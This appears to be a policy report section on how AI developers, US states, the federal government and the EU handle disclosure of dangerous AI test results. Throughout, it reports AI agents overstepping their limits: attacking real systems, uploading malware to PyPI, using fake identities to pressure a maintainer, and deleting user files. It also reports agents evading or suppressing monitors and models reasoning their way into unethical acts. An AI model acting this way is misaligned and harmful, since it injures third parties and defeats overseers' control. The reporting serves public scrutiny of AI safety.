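A blanket ban could discourage disclosure more than hostile press coverage does. If Congress barred all Chinese models from federal work, a developer that had published a thorough report would lose the same contracts as one that had published nothing. But the chairmen also propose a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny. If the government granted waivers only for models with published and independently checked results, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to publish theirs.

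## American developers: publishing bad results about their own models

The leading American developers often publish bad results about their own models by name, usually in a system card on release day. They report misbehaviour less reliably when nobody had planned to test for it. Anthropic took months to find one such case in its own records, and OpenAI acknowledged another only after outside researchers had published it.

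### What system cards admit

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a business test in which the model persuaded itself to fix prices. Anthropic later recalled that the model had first called the practice unethical. The company released the model anyway and has since added pre-release tests for this kind of biased reasoning.

OpenAI admitted on release day that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, and also found that the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, had become substantially less revealing of misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber functions do not fix this weakness. In November the company brought in the outside evaluator Apollo Research to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its safeguards.

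A published warning may not reach the people who need it. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases after OpenAI had warned of the risk.

Google was slower to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out on 16 April 2025, 22 days after it opened an experimental version of the model to the public. Google reported that the model had reached its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which the company sets below the level it considers dangerous. In response, it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

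xAI took longer still. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. That 42-day delay matches the median for late Chinese results, so late publication is not peculiar to China. Both American cases are more than a year old, and the companies' habits may have changed.

The big American developers also differ in how much they say about spontaneous misbehaviour. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI agent searched public documents for cases in which a model misbehaved without a test designed to provoke it. It found 24 with enough detail to use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta, although both took part in METR's wider assessment in early 2026.

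Anthropic's models may not behave any worse than other companies' models. A company that looks harder for incidents and records more of them will have a longer list. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### How AISI and Anthropic reported the Mythos 5 incident

On 28 July 2026, unusual data leaving a test system alerted AISI's security team to the cyber test in which agents had acted against real people. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

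AISI's *Incident Report* came out on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Agents had gone beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also acknowledged that it had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, and that it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

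Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's brief first response, in which the company said it was investigating and called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. That wording emphasized the test rather than the model.

Both organisations published fuller accounts on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic now called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

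*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a technical report by AISI, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, which might have excused its behaviour, but its grounds for this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

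AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents two competing explanations, improved training and the models' awareness of being tested. The public can weigh these because both organisations published. If AISI had reported privately to Anthropic, readers might have seen only the company's interpretation.

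The October account is limited evidence that Anthropic is willing to disclose bad news. AISI had already published the basic facts, so Anthropic could decide only how much to add.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's own records

Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose a similar set of incidents. On 30 July, five days before AISI's report, it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

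Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release, so its records already contained evidence of the three incidents, but it found them only when it searched about 141,000 transcripts. A developer can therefore unintentionally leave a bad result undisclosed because nobody has read the logs.

The first search also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The January incident became public at least seven months after it happened, and might have become public even later if Anthropic had not been preparing for an outside investigation.

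Anthropic also corrected its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to think its targets were simulated. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its statements.

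The company partly blames the mistaken explanation on its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing early seems reasonable as long as the developer later corrects any mistakes, because even a report with a mistaken explanation lets other developers check their own test environments. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing such findings outside system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when.

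### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI published two candid incident reports in July. One covered an internal model that misbehaved while staff used it, and the other covered a cyber test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the company had not publicly disclosed another episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, published that story on 4 September, the day after Astra's release. They had found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks, according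 to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The wiki episode is probably better evidence of OpenAI's habits than the Astra system card, because nobody outside the company was expecting a report about a dormant wiki. Readers do expect a system card on release day and notice if it is missing.

OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misalignment. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended, whether in training, testing or use. Outsiders could at least judge the company against a published framework, but following it would be voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

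### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators mostly used to test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

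Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require redactions.

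OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs.
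- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

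The table compares the terms for three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, after OpenAI receives an advance copy |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
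| What the company can keep out altogether | No veto over the report | Information from talks with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | All results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

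OpenAI's protocols also cover the timing of publication, and the company can ask assessors to delay a report.

Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, the kind the public knows least about. Its agreement bars it from publishing the results for such a model, even if it finds that the model deceives its users. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on the finding without making it public.

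Redaction can also hide important evidence even when the company has no veto. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

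METR's access also let outsiders compare one of Anthropic's public claims with the private version. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but the difference matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay concern models that can compress two years of progress into one.

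Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage employees from sharing bad news. By contrast, Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR for the investigation of its four incidents.

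OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" but plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

METR's independence from Anthropic is also open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The terms Anthropic announced a month later ban it from vetoing reports, but they do not resolve this concern because Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement.

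### Is this candour also marketing?

The suspicion sceptics voiced about Mythos Preview came up again after Anthropic's July disclosure. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to a headline about the disclosure with the question "Real worry or marketing?" A reputation for honesty may help a developer win customers and influence lawmakers. Anthropic cites its incidents as a reason to support slowing frontier AI development, which would also constrain its competitors.

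However, marketing does not easily explain why Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning, that its first explanation was wrong, and that one of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning would have misled it. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's skill could have left all of that out. AISI, which has no model to sell, independently found the same tendency in Mythos 5.

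Anthropic's figure for research speed does not fit a simple marketing explanation either. A claim that AI had doubled the pace of its research would have impressed many investors, yet Anthropic chose more modest wording. It may have wanted to avoid the awkward questions that a doubling would have raised about its promises to delay.

A true result is useful even if publishing it also helps the company. Publishing only some bad results is a bigger problem, because a reputation for openness can lead readers to assume too readily that silence means nothing went wrong. After OpenAI published two frank reports in July, a reader that August could reasonably have concluded that it would also have disclosed something like the wiki episode.

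## American law: what California, New York and Washington require

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk tests whenever they release a model. The developer decides how much detail to include. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. The federal government has a voluntary testing framework but keeps the text secret. In June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

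### Which developers and dangers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards that total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

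California's law makes no exception for foreign companies or open-weight models. Posting a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the law covers open-weight releases, which China's filing system leaves out. But a Chinese developer that trains with less computing power than the law's threshold would not be covered, and California might struggle to collect a fine from a company in China.

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

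- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that turns an unskilled criminal into a skilled hacker does not clearly fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because a human is directing the attack. A company could therefore argue that the law does not require it to publish the results of tests for this capability, even though many developers treat that kind of help as a danger threshold in their own frameworks.

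### What they must publish

A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer sets and checks its danger thresholds, but the developer chooses the thresholds. It can also weaken them later, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

A developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. A large developer that published its card weeks after release, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now probably be breaking the law.

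SB 53 does not say what a summary of results must contain, so a company does not have to give a score, the number of attempts, or the safeguards active during the test. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee backed amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded its capability thresholds, but the final law does not include that requirement.

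Developers may redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 does not call for companies to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. It also does not provide for routine review of redactions.

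Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

### What only the state sees

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers submit these summaries confidentially. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

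Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A dangerous test result is not an incident by itself. The definition covers catastrophic harm that has occurred, and deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

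The incident reports are confidential too. From 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents. Like CAICT's averages over unnamed Chinese models, the yearly report could reveal a general problem without showing customers which products have it.

### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

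The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

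According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. The maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, although they must publish basic reports.

### An invented company with a dangerous biology result

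Suppose a San Diego company called Torrey AI has $800 million in revenue and has trained a model above the computing threshold. It asks 40 novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Of the 20 who use the model with its refusals removed, 14 succeed, compared with 5 of the 20 who work without it. Torrey's framework sets the threshold for dangerous capability at a doubling of the success rate, which the model exceeds. Torrey then adds filters, which block 96% of dangerous requests in its tests.

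On release day, Torrey could publish a short statement that the model had reached its biological threshold, that it had added safeguards, and that an outside firm had reviewed the work. This would probably satisfy SB 53, but the public would not learn that the success rate had nearly tripled or that 4% of dangerous requests got past the filters. Torrey might not have to declare these omissions as redactions, because the law requires only a summary.

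If Torrey wrote only that its tests "could not rule out" a dangerous capability, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. Torrey could reply that its trial of 40 people was small and that it had described the uncertainty in good faith.

The public would learn much less if Torrey did not release the model, or found the danger too late.

| What Torrey does | What the public learns | What the state learns |
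|---|---|---|
| Releases the model after the test | A summary of the result | The same summary, plus any confidential assessment of internal use |
| Uses the model only internally | Nothing about the result | A confidential summary, if Torrey assesses the risk from internal use |
| Abandons the model without using it | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Discovers the danger after release | Possibly nothing until it releases a substantially modified version | Possibly nothing, unless a critical safety incident follows |

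A Torrey employee who ran the trial could report the full figures to the attorney general. That report would also be exempt from the public records law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, says that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. SB 53 does not require outside testing, so in Torrey's case the state might have nothing to compare with the company's summary.

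### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cyber risk, and the group said the company had released it without the extra safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company admitted its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

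The Midas Project's next complaint was about missing results. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Its system cards for GPT-5.6 (preview and full release) and Astra contained no such tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control.

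An outsider could find this gap because OpenAI had written down what it would assess. The Seoul commitments allowed similar comparisons, but SB 53 also lets the state seek a fine. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

SB 53 did not cover the most serious known OpenAI incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is plausible, since a cyberattack can be alarming without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

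Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not cite SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

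In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the state is singling it out for a challenge every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

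Bonta's case also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Boone, Bonta cited the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is risky, but staying silent carries a legal risk too, because Bonta also faults OpenAI for withholding information.

### New York's RAISE Act

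New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the resulting amendments, which brought the act into line with California's SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the revised law narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025.

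New York, like California, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written article in The Machine Herald, gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and has broad power to write rules under it. It might be able to use that power to specify what a summary of test results must contain, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law on frontier AI based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

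### Washington's secret testing framework

President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

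The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Constantin (2026) reported the refusal two days later in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The government still had not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

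*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce its request. In September the government produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

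Protect Democracy narrowed its request that month to a few categories, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the identities of the "trusted partners" under it. On 30 October the government answered that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government claimed exemptions for it that protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

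There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not obviously justify hiding who takes part or what legal authority the government is using. Even China's filing system, which keeps test results private, publishes its standards and a list of approved services, while the American public has neither for the federal framework.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, which reports both episodes, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

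It is unclear whether published test results prompted the government's action. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities two months earlier, but officials may have acted on private tests, intelligence or something else.

If officials acted because of a system card, other developers would have a strong commercial reason to describe their next results more vaguely. Publishing less would not have protected Anthropic if officials acted on private information instead. Until the government explains its reasons, a cautious company may assume that publishing prompted the action.

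### Bills in Congress

Congress was still considering frontier AI legislation in autumn 2026. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

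Those terms do not settle what developers would have to publish, but the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. President Trump had already issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the California and New York laws without requiring publication itself, American developers could again decide for themselves whether to publish a bad result on release day.

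## The European Union: reports to the AI Office and summaries for the public

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to give the European AI Office all their test results relevant to large-scale risk, with sample transcripts and almost no redactions. Neither California nor China requires that much. The Code calls for a high-level public summary only where it is "necessary", so the public may get nothing. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying law on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent companies many questions but had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two it had pressed hardest.

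### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties of a developer with such a model:

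- evaluate the model to identify and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The Act's four duties do not include publishing the results. The Act says little about how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), regulators assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, and a company that does not sign must explain to the AI Office how else it complies.

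The Code's Safety and Security chapter implements Article 55 through two main documents, a safety framework with risk tiers that the company sets itself and a Model Report for each model. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. China's filing tests barely cover these risks.

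Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, though each company decides what is acceptable. This promise resembles the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments, and neither makes an exception for competition.

### What goes into a Model Report

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for far more detail than most system cards contain. The table compares the Model Report with the summary the public may see.

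| Subject | Model Report for the AI Office | Public summary, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with the tasks, scoring and any human baselines | A high-level description of the risk assessment results |
| Examples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request | None required |
| Safeguards | What they are, why they are good enough and where they fall short | A high-level description |
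| Reasons for release | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | None required |
| Future models | Plans for the next six months | None required |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Deadline | When the model goes on the market | None stated |

A company has to submit a random sample of test transcripts along with its scores. If a model scores low on a hacking test, an official can use the transcripts to see whether it failed at the task or refused it. The report must also compare the risk the model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses when testers have drawn out its full abilities.

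Torrey AI, the invented company from the California example, would have to give the AI Office the full figures from its trial with novices and its filter tests. It would also have to explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company can get up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risks. The interim report need not include the test results, so customers could use a model for about three weeks before the regulator sees the results.

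A signatory must update the report if it has good reason to think that its case for release no longer holds, for example because the model gained new tools or caused a near miss. If the update is prompted by a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish it before offering the changed model to customers. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. If Torrey discovered the danger only after release, the AI Office would therefore learn about it, whereas California might not.

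The EU's Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own staff does not have to submit one. California does better in this case, because it would at least get a confidential summary if the company had assessed the risk.

Signatories report serious incidents separately. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in its own records, and a delay like that would not by itself cause a company to miss the deadline.

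### When the public gets a summary

Under the Code's measure on public transparency, signatories will publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Report, for example on their websites, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition limits how much a company has to publish, and may mean it doesn't have to publish anything. The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the developer decides first, and the AI Office could later disagree.

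The Code's condition for publishing a summary would be pointless if it were never met or always met. A developer therefore can't rely solely on the argument that the AI Office already has the full report, because the Office receives it in every case. A campaigner's argument that outsiders always help to assess risk fails too, because it would make the condition apply every time. The Code tells readers to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours publication in doubtful cases. The argument for publishing is strongest when other people have to act on a result, such as software companies that need to know a new model can find flaws in their products.

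The Code also does not require a summary to include scores, the number of attempts or the version tested. A company does not have to describe what it removed, although California generally requires this. Torrey could publish the same short statement in Europe as in California.

The Code does not require a public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have been through the full risk assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

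The new model then has to meet three conditions. It must not create a materially different way for harm to happen. Its scores on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

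The exemption is reasonable for the many small variants that developers release, the same variants that made the Chinese disclosure rate hard to interpret. But it could also let risk rise gradually. An exempt model that has been through the full assessment can presumably become the reference for the next one, so if five successive models each scored 2% higher than their reference, the fifth would score about 10% higher than the original reference model.

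CSET criticises these limits for significantly reducing public scrutiny of developers' safety practices. It is also hard to tell whether companies are keeping this promise, because they do not have to label anything as a summary under the Code and an ordinary system card could count as one. Many American system cards predate the Code and are more detailed than it requires, so they are poor evidence that European law made companies publish. A European who wants to know about an American model may learn as much from the report that California requires on release day.

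### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on disclosure, because Article 55 does not mention a public summary. A company that refuses to sign still has to evaluate its models and report serious incidents, but it has not promised to publish anything. Meta nevertheless published a new safety framework in April 2026.

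Signing the Code brings some legal protection, but not immunity. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the AI Office to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

### Chinese and open-weight models

No major Chinese developer was on that first list. The Act still applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and its recitals include direct downloads as one way of doing so. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. On paper, a Chinese company that posts the weights of a sufficiently powerful model therefore owes the AI Office the same evaluations as OpenAI does, even though China's own filing rules would not require it to submit anything.

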